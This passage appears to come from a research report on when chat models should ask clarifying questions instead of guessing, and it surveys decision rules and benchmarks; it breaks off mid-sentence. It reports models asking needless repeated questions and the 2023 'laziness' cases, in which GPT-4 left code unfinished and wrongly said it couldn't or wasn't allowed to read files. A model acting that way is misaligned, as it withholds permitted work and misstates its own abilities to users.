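The cases for attempting first and for asking first rest on different estimates of the same three quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss to the user if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost to the user of a question that would settle the matter. Guessing costs the user $pL$ on average and asking costs $c$, so the model should ask only when

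$$pL > c$$

Suppose the model's best guess is that the boss is retiring, and that this is wrong for 30 users in 100, so $p = 0.3$. Reading and answering a question takes the user two minutes, so $c = 2$. If the user can spot a wrong guess at once and fix it with a short message, $L$ might be 3. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.9 minutes, which is less than $c$, so the model should write the speech. But if the user notices the mistake only just before the party, the draft is useless and $L$ might be 10. The expected loss rises to 3 minutes, so the model should ask.

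In other words, the model should ask when $p$ is greater than $c/L$. A question is justified if the model's guess would be wrong more than two times in three for the easily fixed draft, or more than one time in five for the useless one. Anthropic's exception for children's medicine fits the rule, because a wrong dose makes $L$ so large that even a small chance of error justifies asking.

### Two thresholds from 1999

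*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a more general version of this rule, for software in which either the program or the user can start a task. Horvitz applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

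Each outcome has a utility. If $p(G)$ is the probability that the user has the goal $G$, the expected utility of acting is

$$p(G)\,u(A,G) + [1 - p(G)]\,u(A,\neg G)$$

where $u(A,G)$ is the utility of acting when the user has the goal and $u(A,\neg G)$ the utility of acting when they don't. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks whichever comes out highest. This typically gives two thresholds. Below the lower one the program does nothing, above the upper one it acts, and in between it asks.

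A chat model has already received a request, so usually only the upper threshold matters. If a right guess has utility 0, a wrong guess $-L$ and a question $-c$, that threshold is $1 - c/L$. Guessing is better than asking when the probability that the guess is right exceeds this threshold, which is the same rule as before.

Horvitz stressed that the utilities change with the situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. He also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. A chat model can similarly write a speech that thanks the boss and wishes her well without saying why she is leaving, which is blander but suits almost every user.

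### Questions that settle only part of the matter

Decision theorists call the general form of the calculation the expected value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to chat models. Let $b$ be the model's belief about what the user wants, expressed as probabilities, and $V(b)$ the expected utility of the best action under that belief. A question $q$ has several possible answers $y$, each of which would change the belief to some $b_y$. The value of the question is

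$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and repeats this until no question is worth its cost. A question that settles everything has value $pL$.

Suppose that seven bosses in ten are retiring, two are moving to another job and one has lost her job, and that $L$ is 10. "Why is she leaving?" removes the whole expected loss of 3. "Is she retiring?" is worth less, because after a "no" the model would guess that she is moving to another job and still be wrong for one user in ten overall. This question lowers the expected loss from 3 to 1, so it is worth 2, which is no more than it costs.

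A question about something important is still worth nothing if no answer would change the work. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a planning task about blending sweets in which the records have the wrong prices for two ingredients, maltose and glucose syrup. Correcting either price lowers the best possible profit, but only correcting the maltose price changes which blend is best. Asking about glucose syrup would reveal a drop in profit that no blend could avoid.

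Leaving aside the time and effort a question takes, asking can never make the expected result worse, because the model can always ignore the answer and write the draft it was going to write. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this well-known result. For any fixed action, expected utility is linear in the belief, so $V$, the maximum over actions, is convex. The beliefs $b_y$ that the model might hold after an answer average out to its current belief $b$, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $V(b_y)$ is at least $V(b)$. The proof assumes that the model updates its beliefs correctly and that asking changes nothing else.

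Information gain, by contrast, measures how much a question reduces uncertainty, whether or not the answer matters to the task. Asking which year the boss joined the company rules out dozens of possibilities but may barely change the speech. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures on ambiguous factual questions, using a small model and simulated users. The version based on value reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions on average. The version based on information gain asked up to nine and stayed just below 0.54. The scores were so close that the main benefit of using value was fewer questions.

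### Several questions at once

The value of one answer can depend on the other answers. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a missing fact by the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that even the safest plan risks without it. In a task about planning door-to-door rides, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00. A planner who has only the records risks a loss of 0.353 by not knowing this, while one who knows all the other missing facts risks 0.007. A 25-minute limit on rides has no value on its own, but a value of 0.141 once the planner knows the other missing facts.

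For the speech, asking whether the boss's colleagues know why she is leaving matters a great deal if she lost her job but hardly at all if she is retiring. A model that scores questions one at a time can therefore miss two questions that would be worth asking together. Dong and colleagues' method and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method both look only one question ahead.

### Users who don't know the answer

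If only a fraction $a$ of users can answer the question, the rule becomes roughly $apL > c$. With the useless draft, asking why the boss is leaving is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of users know. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, points out that the most answerable questions are often the least useful. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer may not help much. Most users couldn't answer a question about the internal state of a cache manager, even though it might help identify the problem.

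Other users haven't decided what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes someone who knows they want a pet in a piece of work but hasn't yet thought of a cat. Asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help them decide, but showing them a cat might. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes showing such users rough drafts, such as a list of themes for a literature review or one finished paragraph to show the tone.

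### A draft that carries its own question

A model can also write the speech, say that it assumed a retirement, and ask whether that is right. Suppose the extra line takes 0.2 minutes to read and leads the user to notice a wrong guess early, which cuts $L$ from 10 to 3. The user then loses an expected $0.2 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.1$ minutes, compared with 2 if the model asks first and 3 if it guesses silently. This advantage disappears if a correction would come too late to reduce $L$.

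*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) presents a simple version of this trade-off in the instructions for a simulated shopping task. A question uses up some of the shopper's patience and a refused purchase uses up twice as much, but a shopper who refuses a product explains what is wrong with it. If either the shopper's answer or that explanation would tell the model enough to choose the right product, the model should ask only when its best guess is more likely wrong than right.

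Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how the calculation changes when users can correct an answer. At the highest word limit they tried with the small model, allowing corrections reduced the average number of questions from 5.6 to 2.6. Users made 1.3 corrections on average, and the answers were about as good. The other methods they compared, including ordinary prompting, produced more questions when corrections were possible.

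But the simulated users may have been better at correcting mistakes than people are. Human readers reviewed 18 conversations in which the simulated user had rejected an answer, and they would have accepted 10 of those answers. Six of the 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The sample is small, but it supports the worry that people let plausible wrong answers pass. People who notice a mistake also may not explain it. In Tang and colleagues' study, 19 participants played staff who knew facts that the planning model lacked. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Both results suggest that tests with simulated users often underestimate $L$.

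### How people decide whether to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's questions follow this kind of rule. In the first experiment, 125 people imagined scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking "What drinks do you have?" The customer was either equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, or almost certain to want one rather than the other. The bar had two or four drinks of each kind. Participants could list all the drinks, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

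With a long menu, people asked questions more often when they couldn't predict what the customer wanted. With a short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything instead. This makes sense because listing four drinks takes little effort and covers every possibility.

The researchers explain the pattern with expected regret, the average gap between the best response available now and the response a person would choose with full information. It equals the value of a question that settles everything, which in the simple rule is $pL$. In their model, the chance of asking is

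$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(R - c)}}$$

where $R$ is the expected regret, $c$ the point at which asking becomes more likely than not, and $\tau$ how sharply behaviour changes around that point. The values they fitted to the data put $c$ at 0.18. They imply a regret of about 0.32 for a long menu and an unpredictable customer, 0.17 for a long menu and a predictable one, and 0.11 for a short menu in either case. Versions of the model that ignored uncertainty or the effort of a full answer fitted the data worse.

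In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to respond to an instruction in various ways, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Ratings for asking a question were about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but more uncertainty didn't raise them further. They were only about 4 points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, than when it would be minor, such as opening the wrong cabinet.

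People therefore seem to follow the rule only loosely. A threshold would produce a jump followed by a plateau, but opening the wrong cabinet does almost no harm, so under the rule most people would just open one. They may ask out of habit or politeness. Participants were also only imagining these situations. The experiments did not vary how much trouble it was to ask, so they test only one side of the inequality.

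### When a request is ambiguous to only some models

The chance of a wrong guess depends on the model as well as the request. *What Is a Clarification?* gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can give both answers can ask which film the user means, but if it can give only one, asking would not help it give the other. The paper calls the full set of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the subset a particular model can give "model ambiguity".

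To find that part, the researchers have the model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and then answer those questions from scratch. They keep an answer if the model gives it again at least 60% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini, this method recovered exactly the right set of answers for 54% of 100 carefully checked questions. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the figure was 35%, and a simpler existing method did better. Telling models to base their decision on the answers they could already give did little to improve results consistently.

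The distinction matters most for factual questions. It matters less for the leaving speech, because any current chat model can write one for a retirement or a redundancy, so the request is ambiguous to all of them. The method also treats every reading as equally likely, which leaves out most of what $p$ measures. If 99 users in 100 mean the 1967 film, a model that can answer both readings would still ask all 100 which one they mean.

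### What a chat model can estimate

A chat model can often estimate $p$ reasonably well when it can identify the possible readings and roughly how common they are. Dong and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave were fairly accurate in an animal-guessing game but less so in medical diagnosis. The estimate leaves out any reading the model fails to identify, so the true $p$ can be much higher than the model's figure.

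$L$ is harder to estimate because it depends on what the user will do with the result. A model can recognise that deleting files is riskier than drafting a toast, but it usually can't tell whether the user will check the toast before reading it out. Models are also poor at picking out the details that matter. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of those that didn't. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

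More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when they raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions and its answers improved little. They suggest that the model spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than on deciding whether to ask.

The user's cost, $c$, is the quantity a model has the least information about. Dong and colleagues assumed a fixed cost per question and gave it to the model. Even then, their method asked too many questions when the cost was high. At the highest cost they tried in a guessing game, it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had users limit how many words they would read and write, and LookOut let users set the thresholds directly. In an ordinary chat, the model has only hints, such as "quick draft, party's in ten minutes".

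## How often chat models ask when they could answer

Chat models usually answer unclear requests without asking questions first. Researchers found in 2026 that when they sent models a single unclear request and didn't encourage questions, the models asked first in at most about 11% of cases. They asked even less often when the request was clear. The rate can pass 40% when the prompt encourages questions, but many of the extra questions are needless.

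### How researchers measure over-asking

A test of over-asking needs clear requests as well as unclear ones, because a model that asked about everything would get full marks if all the requests were unclear. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) made matched pairs of clear and unclear questions by removing a detail from each of 200 trivia questions. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?"

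Most recent studies then use another language model, known as a judge, to label each response as an answer, a question or both. A user simulator replies to any questions the model asks. Kuhn and colleagues gave their simulator the clear version of each question, so that when the model asked who "she" was, it could say Judi Dench. They checked a sample by hand and found that the simulator replied correctly 98.8% of the time on the trivia questions. On questions about two things with the same name, it was right only 67.7% of the time, because it sometimes gave a detail that was true of both.

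The score also has to charge for needless questions. Kuhn and colleagues use an adjusted accuracy, which can be written as

$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\lambda^{u_i a_i}$$

$N$ is the number of questions, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model's final answer to question $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The exponent is 1 only if the question was clear ($u_i = 1$) and the model asked for clarification anyway ($a_i = 1$). With $\lambda = 0.8$, a correct answer to a clear question counts as 0.8 if the model asked for clarification first.

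In a test of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, ordinary accuracy was 53.5% when the model was made to ask about every question. That was almost the same as the 54.8% it reached when it asked only about questions it had classed as ambiguous. The adjusted scores were 48.3% and 54.4%, respectively. By default, the model never asked about clear questions and scored 34.3%.

Kuhn and colleagues call the value 0.8 arbitrary. On their figures, $\lambda$ would have to fall to about 0.27 before asking about everything did worse than the model's default behaviour. But half of their questions could not be answered without more information. If most requests were clear, a much smaller penalty (a higher $\lambda$) would make constant asking the worse policy.

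The measure also doesn't penalize asking about the wrong thing when the user's question is unclear, and a wrong answer scores zero whether or not the user had to answer a needless question first. Newer tests count more kinds of wasteful questions. The judge in *LHAW* (2026), a test for agents on long tasks, flags repeated questions, questions about things the task already states, and long series of questions that improve the result too little.

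Some studies report only how often a model made the right choice between asking and answering. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly for 78%, 76% and 59% of requests in three test sets. Those figures don't show whether its mistakes were asking needlessly or failing to ask. The standard for which requests need a question may also differ between test sets. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on examples from one set chose correctly for 90% of that set's test requests, but for only 56% of those in another set.

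### Short factual questions

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of short factual questions. Human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one task the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

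When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 recognised 15%. But when asked to answer the questions, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, and most asked on fewer than 1%. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time and very rarely refused. They asked even less often when Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages. Haiku, a small Claude model, went from 4.9% to 2.4%.

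Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. That is a fair description of the gap, but the models were fairly poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Claude Sonnet did best, with 55% and 30%. A model that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore ask many needless questions. Haiku did ask a few, but slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4%) than when it was ambiguous (4.9%).

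The exact rates are not fully reliable because the judge's figures conflict. The judge, GPT-5 nano, recorded that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asked for clarification in 0.3% of cases and never refused. At least 99.2% of its responses should therefore have contained only an answer, but the judge put that figure at 91.7%. Even if all the remaining responses had contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked in only 8.3% of cases.

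The study's coverage is a bigger limitation. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and Su and Cardie told them to answer the questions directly. A short factual question is also very different from a request for a speech or a holiday plan, because a model that picks one Annie can complete the whole task in a sentence.

### Requests from a commercial assistant

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One hides what the user wants done but keeps the details, so a request to summarise an article in five bullet points becomes a request to "work on" it in five bullet points. The other also removes most of the details, leaving only "Help me work on this article".

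GPT-5.4 asked first on 1.6% of the requests with a hidden aim and 10.8% of the very vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% and 8.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 1.6% and 2.0%. Among these four models, the researchers reported a rate on the complete requests only for Qwen, which asked on 1.6% of those too.

Two graduate students reviewed 100 of the vague requests and judged that nearly all of them warranted a question. This counts against the models, though less than it would if the students hadn't seen each vague request next to the complete one. Someone who has just read that the user wants a private room and can spend $120 a head will naturally think a model should ask about "Palo Alto Japanese food", but a user who typed those words might be happy with a list of five restaurants and a line about prices.

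### When the prompt invites questions

A prompt encouraging Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions made it ask much more often, but not much better at choosing when to ask. With the prompt, it responded with a question to about 38% of requests with a hidden aim, 47% of very vague requests, and 43% of complete requests, which needed no question.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes every model choose between answering and asking. The prompt tells the model to answer if the request is clear and to ask if it isn't. Each response must begin with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is", so a model can't write a draft and end it with a question. The researchers tested ten models on 1,020 vague requests, mostly written by other models, and continued each one with replies from six types of simulated user.

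On the first turn, where asking always counted as correct, the models asked between 53% and 89% of the time. GPT-4.1 asked 78% of the time, compared with 0.3% in Su and Cardie's study. The requests were different, but the gap is so large that the prompt probably explains much of it.

The correct next step depends on the user's reply. The model should answer if the user gives a precise reply or declines to say more, and ask again if the reply is vague. The table shows how often six of the models did what the test counts as correct.

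| Model | Answers after a precise reply | Answers after the user declines to say more | Asks again after a vague reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 81.9% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 31.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 36.5% |

When simulated users gave the details Claude Sonnet 4.5 had asked for, it went on to answer only 37% of the time. For example, a user who wants a three-day trip planned might be asked for the destination, dates and budget, and reply that it's Kyoto from 12 to 14 March, with $800 to spend and a liking for temples. Other simulated users told the model to make the plan and said anything would be fine, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered in only 14.5% of cases.

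Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models ask too little. They base this mainly on longer conversations, where the models made the correct choice less often as the turns went on. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87% on the first turn to 21% on the third. But the third turn comes only after the user has been vague, contradictory, wrong or off the subject, and the test still counts another question as correct. A model that stops asking at that point and drafts something loses marks, though a real user might welcome the draft.

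Some of the apparent over-asking may be reasonable too. Luo and colleagues set the correct choice by the type of user and didn't check what was still missing from each conversation. A precise reply answers the model's question, but the request may still lack other details. Missing details don't justify asking again once the user has told the model to go ahead, yet nine of the ten models answered less than 60% of the time in those cases.

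### Counting the cost of a whole conversation

A model can ask one good question and then spoil the conversation with four more. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, therefore score the conversation as a whole. The reward is

$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model ends up with what the user meant and 0 otherwise, and $C$ grows with the number of tokens the model produces. $P$ adds up penalties, for example for questions that don't separate the possible meanings, or that come after the meaning is already clear.

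They compare this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that works from a list of the possible meanings and the questions that would separate them. The difference is the model's regret. To make requests comparable, they divide it by the most that asking could have gained:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate}}}$$

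$R_{\text{immediate}}$ is the reward for the best answer without any questions. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering straight away. A score above 1 means the user would have been better off if the model had answered straight away.

Ta and colleagues tested 13 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on ambiguous factual questions and allowed up to five clarifying questions per conversation. Most models asked between one and two. GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 on average, found the right meaning 79% of the time and had a normalised regret of 0.58. K2-Think V2 asked 4.1 and found the right meaning 74% of the time. Its regret of 8.75 was the worst by far, though most of that came from the length of its output. The related model K2-V2 asked almost no questions, found the right meaning 39% of the time and had a regret of 1.02.

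Questions also helped less when the simulated user was vague. Qwen 3.5 Flash went from asking 1.1 questions per conversation to 2.0, but its success rate still fell from 71% to 67%.

The test doesn't measure how often models ask about clear requests, because Ta and colleagues kept only questions that were visibly ambiguous and had no dominant meaning. It includes one everyday task, in which the model recommends a product based on a user's description. The three models tested on it asked between 2.1 and 2.9 questions on average. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. By this measure, none of them did noticeably better than recommending something at once, and Grok did much worse. The result depends on how heavily the score penalises length, but it is some of the best evidence that models can over-ask on ordinary requests.

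### What needless questions look like

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions separately. It tests models on factual questions and on requests for database queries and charts. The simulated user can only state preferences from a fixed list. If a question isn't about any of them, the user tells the model to use its best judgement.

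An irrelevant question counts for less early on, when the model knows little. Each one adds

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1 - r/n}}$$

to the score, where $I$ is the number of sensible readings of the request, $n$ the number of details that need settling and $r$ the number settled so far. With two readings and one unsettled detail, an irrelevant question counts as a half before the user settles it and as one afterwards.

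Without any instruction about ambiguity, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models asked almost no needless questions, but they made about one wrong assumption per conversation. Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 that the requests would be ambiguous and instructed it to always clarify everything and assume nothing. The table gives its averages per conversation before and after this instruction.

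| Task | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (discounted) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 → 0.28 | 0.12 → 1.83 | 0.02 → 0.91 | 63.5% → 59.8% |
| Database queries | 0.89 → 0.34 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 1.64 | 66.2% → 61.7% |
| Charts | 1.16 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.60 | 69.5% → 70.1% |

GPT-5.4 made far fewer wrong assumptions, but its final answers were slightly worse on two of the three tasks. On factual questions, the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

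Dutta and colleagues list the patterns behind these figures. In one, the model keeps drawing finer distinctions within a point the user has already settled. For example, a user explains that by "why" they meant what made something possible, not what motivated it, and the model divides that into narrower versions and asks which one they want. With the leaving speech, the user might say the tone should be warm, and the model would ask whether that means affectionate or merely friendly. Models also work out what the user wants and then ask them to confirm it, or reopen a settled point in different words.

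The irrelevant questions tend to be about choices the user has already made or doesn't care about. Models ask whether to show a sum, an average or a count when the request implies which, offer filters the user didn't mention, or ask about the chart type when the user has specified one. Some ask about the format of an answer when its content is unclear.

GPT-5.4 did better with a more careful prompt, which told it to ask only about real ambiguities, put all its questions in one message and treat each reply as final. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions or needless questions rose from 32% to 39% on factual questions, from 36% to 45% on database queries and from 20% to 32% on charts. Most conversations still had at least one of these faults.

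Agents ask needless questions as well. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of models that operate a computer for a user, the models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with what the user needed.

### Why users report the opposite

Most of these tests find that models ask too few questions, while many users complain that they ask too many. Both could be right, because the low rates come from a model's first response to a single request, and the high rates come from later responses, after the model has already asked a question. A user who answers one question and gets two more has good reason to complain, even if the model seldom starts by asking.

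Researchers also usually test the underlying models, while people use products, which add a system prompt, tools and sometimes the user's own saved instructions. One prompt that encouraged questions made Qwen3.5-27B ask them on 43% of complete requests, up from about 2%. A saved instruction such as "ask me if anything is unclear", which the user may have forgotten writing, could plausibly have a similar effect.

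The kind of task probably matters even more. In Luo and colleagues' test, nine of the ten models asked for details on the first turn for at least 92% of requests with an unclear goal, such as "Help me write a report". For broad requests, such as "Tell me about quantum computing", the rates ran from 17% to 86%. The prompt had invited questions, so models would ask less often in ordinary use. But the results suggest that tests built on factual questions understate how often models ask when someone wants them to produce something.

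Newer models may ask more, although the evidence comes from agents. On the information tasks in PersonaCUABench, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Models of a similar age can also differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that on long office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. People who use different models could therefore give conflicting but accurate accounts of over-asking.

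Users and researchers may also be counting different things. A judge should ignore a closing offer such as "Would you like a shorter version?", but a user may well count it as another question. A page of tips on writing a speech doesn't attempt the speech, but Su and Cardie's judge would probably count it as an answer because they told it to be lenient and accept any substantive content.

Complaints are a biased sample because people notice every needless question but can't complain about wrong guesses they haven't spotted. A model that needlessly asks about 5% of clear requests would look in a researcher's table as if it hardly ever asks, but someone who sends it 100 clear requests a week would be interrupted five times, which is enough to be annoying.

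The most direct way to check the complaint would be to send models vague requests for speeches, letters and plans, and count how often the response contains no usable version. No test published in 2026 appears to do this. Zhang, Bao and colleagues' test comes closest, but writing and other creative tasks make up only 4.4% of the collection they drew requests from. They also discarded requests that had too little detail to begin with, which are most likely to draw a question. Their judge sorts first responses into asking and answering, so it doesn't record whether an answer contains the requested work.

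Su and Cardie's method of labelling questions and answers separately would suit such a test, with a stricter definition of an answer. Researchers would need to run the test on the products people use, with the system prompts left in place. They would also need to include complete requests, because a model may be right to ask for details when the user writes only "write a speech", but not when the user has already supplied the name, the occasion, the tone and two good stories.

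## Unfinished and unattempted work, called laziness

Users also complain about models that leave part of a job for them to finish, or reply that they can't do it at all. They call this laziness, meaning that the model did less than they asked for and less than it could. A list of questions also leaves the user without the work, so it can look like the same fault. But a question helps only when the model lacks something the user can supply, and many of the complaints that made the word popular had other causes.

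### The complaints of 2023

In late 2023, ChatGPT users began to complain that GPT-4, now several generations old, left code unfinished or told them to write the rest themselves. Digital Trends reproduces a typical complaint, which Rohit Krishnan posted on 28 November. ChatGPT had told him that a file was too long to convert, that it couldn't read a link, and that it wasn't allowed to read a Python file. When he asked for a table, it wrote only the first three lines.

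OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post from ChatGPT's account on 8 December, saying that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". Some users asked how a model could get lazier if nobody had changed it. In a follow-up post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said it didn't mean that the model had changed itself, but that an update might worsen answers to only some prompts, and customers and staff could take a long time to notice. If so, the November update could have caused the problem even though complaints peaked weeks later. One user suggested instead that people had come to expect more of the model or were giving it a wider range of tasks.

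On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind many of the complaints. The company wrote in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that it intended the update to reduce "laziness" and complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of what it had fixed.

The update probably didn't work for everyone. A post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor reported that the new model did worse than its predecessor on a test of lazy coding. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still promising improvement soon afterwards.

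### The winter-break hypothesis

One popular guess was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people work less in December. ChatGPT's system prompt contains the current date, so the model had access to the month.

The developer Rob Lynch tested this on GPT-4 Turbo by sending it the same programming task with two system prompts, one that gave the month as May and one that gave it as December, 477 times each. The average response length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in four million tests.

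Science Times (2023) reported that AI researcher Ian Arawjo called the test fundamentally flawed and could not reproduce the result, even with a sample of 240. A sample of that size should usually reveal a difference as large and consistent as Lynch's figures imply. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described the hypothesis as unproven.

A larger sample also wouldn't have let Lynch distinguish an effect of winter from an arbitrary effect of changing a word, because he compared only two system prompts. Later research suggests that such arbitrary effects are common. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models with settings under which the same prompt always produced the same text. Changing only the date, within 2024 to 2026, altered 38% to 81% of the answers, depending on the model. Answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average.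 The part of the date that mattered most was the month for the two Llama models and the year for Mistral and gpt-oss.

Testing the hypothesis properly requires dates from the whole year. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on every date of 2024 and found no trend in their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with a median correlation of 0.02 between date and accuracy. That measure could miss a winter dip, since winter falls at both ends of the calendar year. But if the models had all learned to do less work in winter, their scores should have fallen on the same dates. Any two models moved in the same direction on only 51% of dates, about what would be expected by chance.

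Neither study included GPT-4 Turbo, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to whether a model finishes a long program. There is little reason to think the season affected GPT-4's answers in December 2023, though the date may well have.

### Measuring skipped code

In *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, describes a test he built to measure laziness more directly. When GPT-4 Turbo skipped part of a program, it often wrote a comment such as "…add logic here…" where the code should have been. But in Aider's existing set of 133 short programming exercises, it did this only on the two or three with the most code.

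Gauthier therefore searched nine popular Python projects for long functions that sat inside a class (a larger block of code) but didn't depend on it. This gave him 89 tasks, in which the model has to move the function out of the class, keep its name and update any code that calls it. The instructions are complete and the job is close to cutting and pasting, so the model doesn't need to ask anything, but it does have to write out a lot of code again.

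To detect skipped code, a program breaks the old and new versions into their grammatical parts and counts them. The moved function must have about as many parts as the original, and the class must have shrunk by about the same number. Comments don't count as parts, so a function that contains only the comment "…include original method body…" fails. Gauthier also counted the tasks in which the model added such comments. He notes that a pass shows the model moved roughly all of the code, but doesn't prove that the code works.

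He then changed the format the model had to use for its edits. In the old format, it wrote a block of code to search for and another to replace it with. In the new one, a unified diff, it marked each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign.

| Model | Score with search-and-replace | Score with unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 59% |

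When GPT-4 Turbo wrote its edits as diffs, the number of tasks on which it left lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. Gauthier suggests that the model writes less like someone leaving notes for a colleague because programs usually read diffs. That is plausible, but reduced laziness can't explain most of the improvement, since the model passed about 36 more tasks with diffs and only 12 tasks had lazy comments before. Many of the other gains probably came from edits that Aider could now apply correctly.

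The June model also couldn't have scored more than 72%, because the files in 28% of the tasks contained more text than it could handle at once.

Users tried to fix the problem by changing their prompts. One replied to OpenAI's December post that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" made it write everything out. Gauthier tried a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code, but it lowered the scores in both formats.

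The word's meaning has since broadened to include complaints about the quality of work that models did attempt. Orlanski, who tests coding agents on programs that they have to extend repeatedly, calls the agents "exceptionally lazy" because they don't reorganise existing code when they should.

### Removing details from long tasks

Agents can also fail at long tasks because the instructions leave something out. Researchers at Scale AI studied this in *LHAW*, published in February 2026. They started with complete tasks from three existing tests, which cover the use of software tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real code. A language model then picked out details to remove and scored each one for priority:

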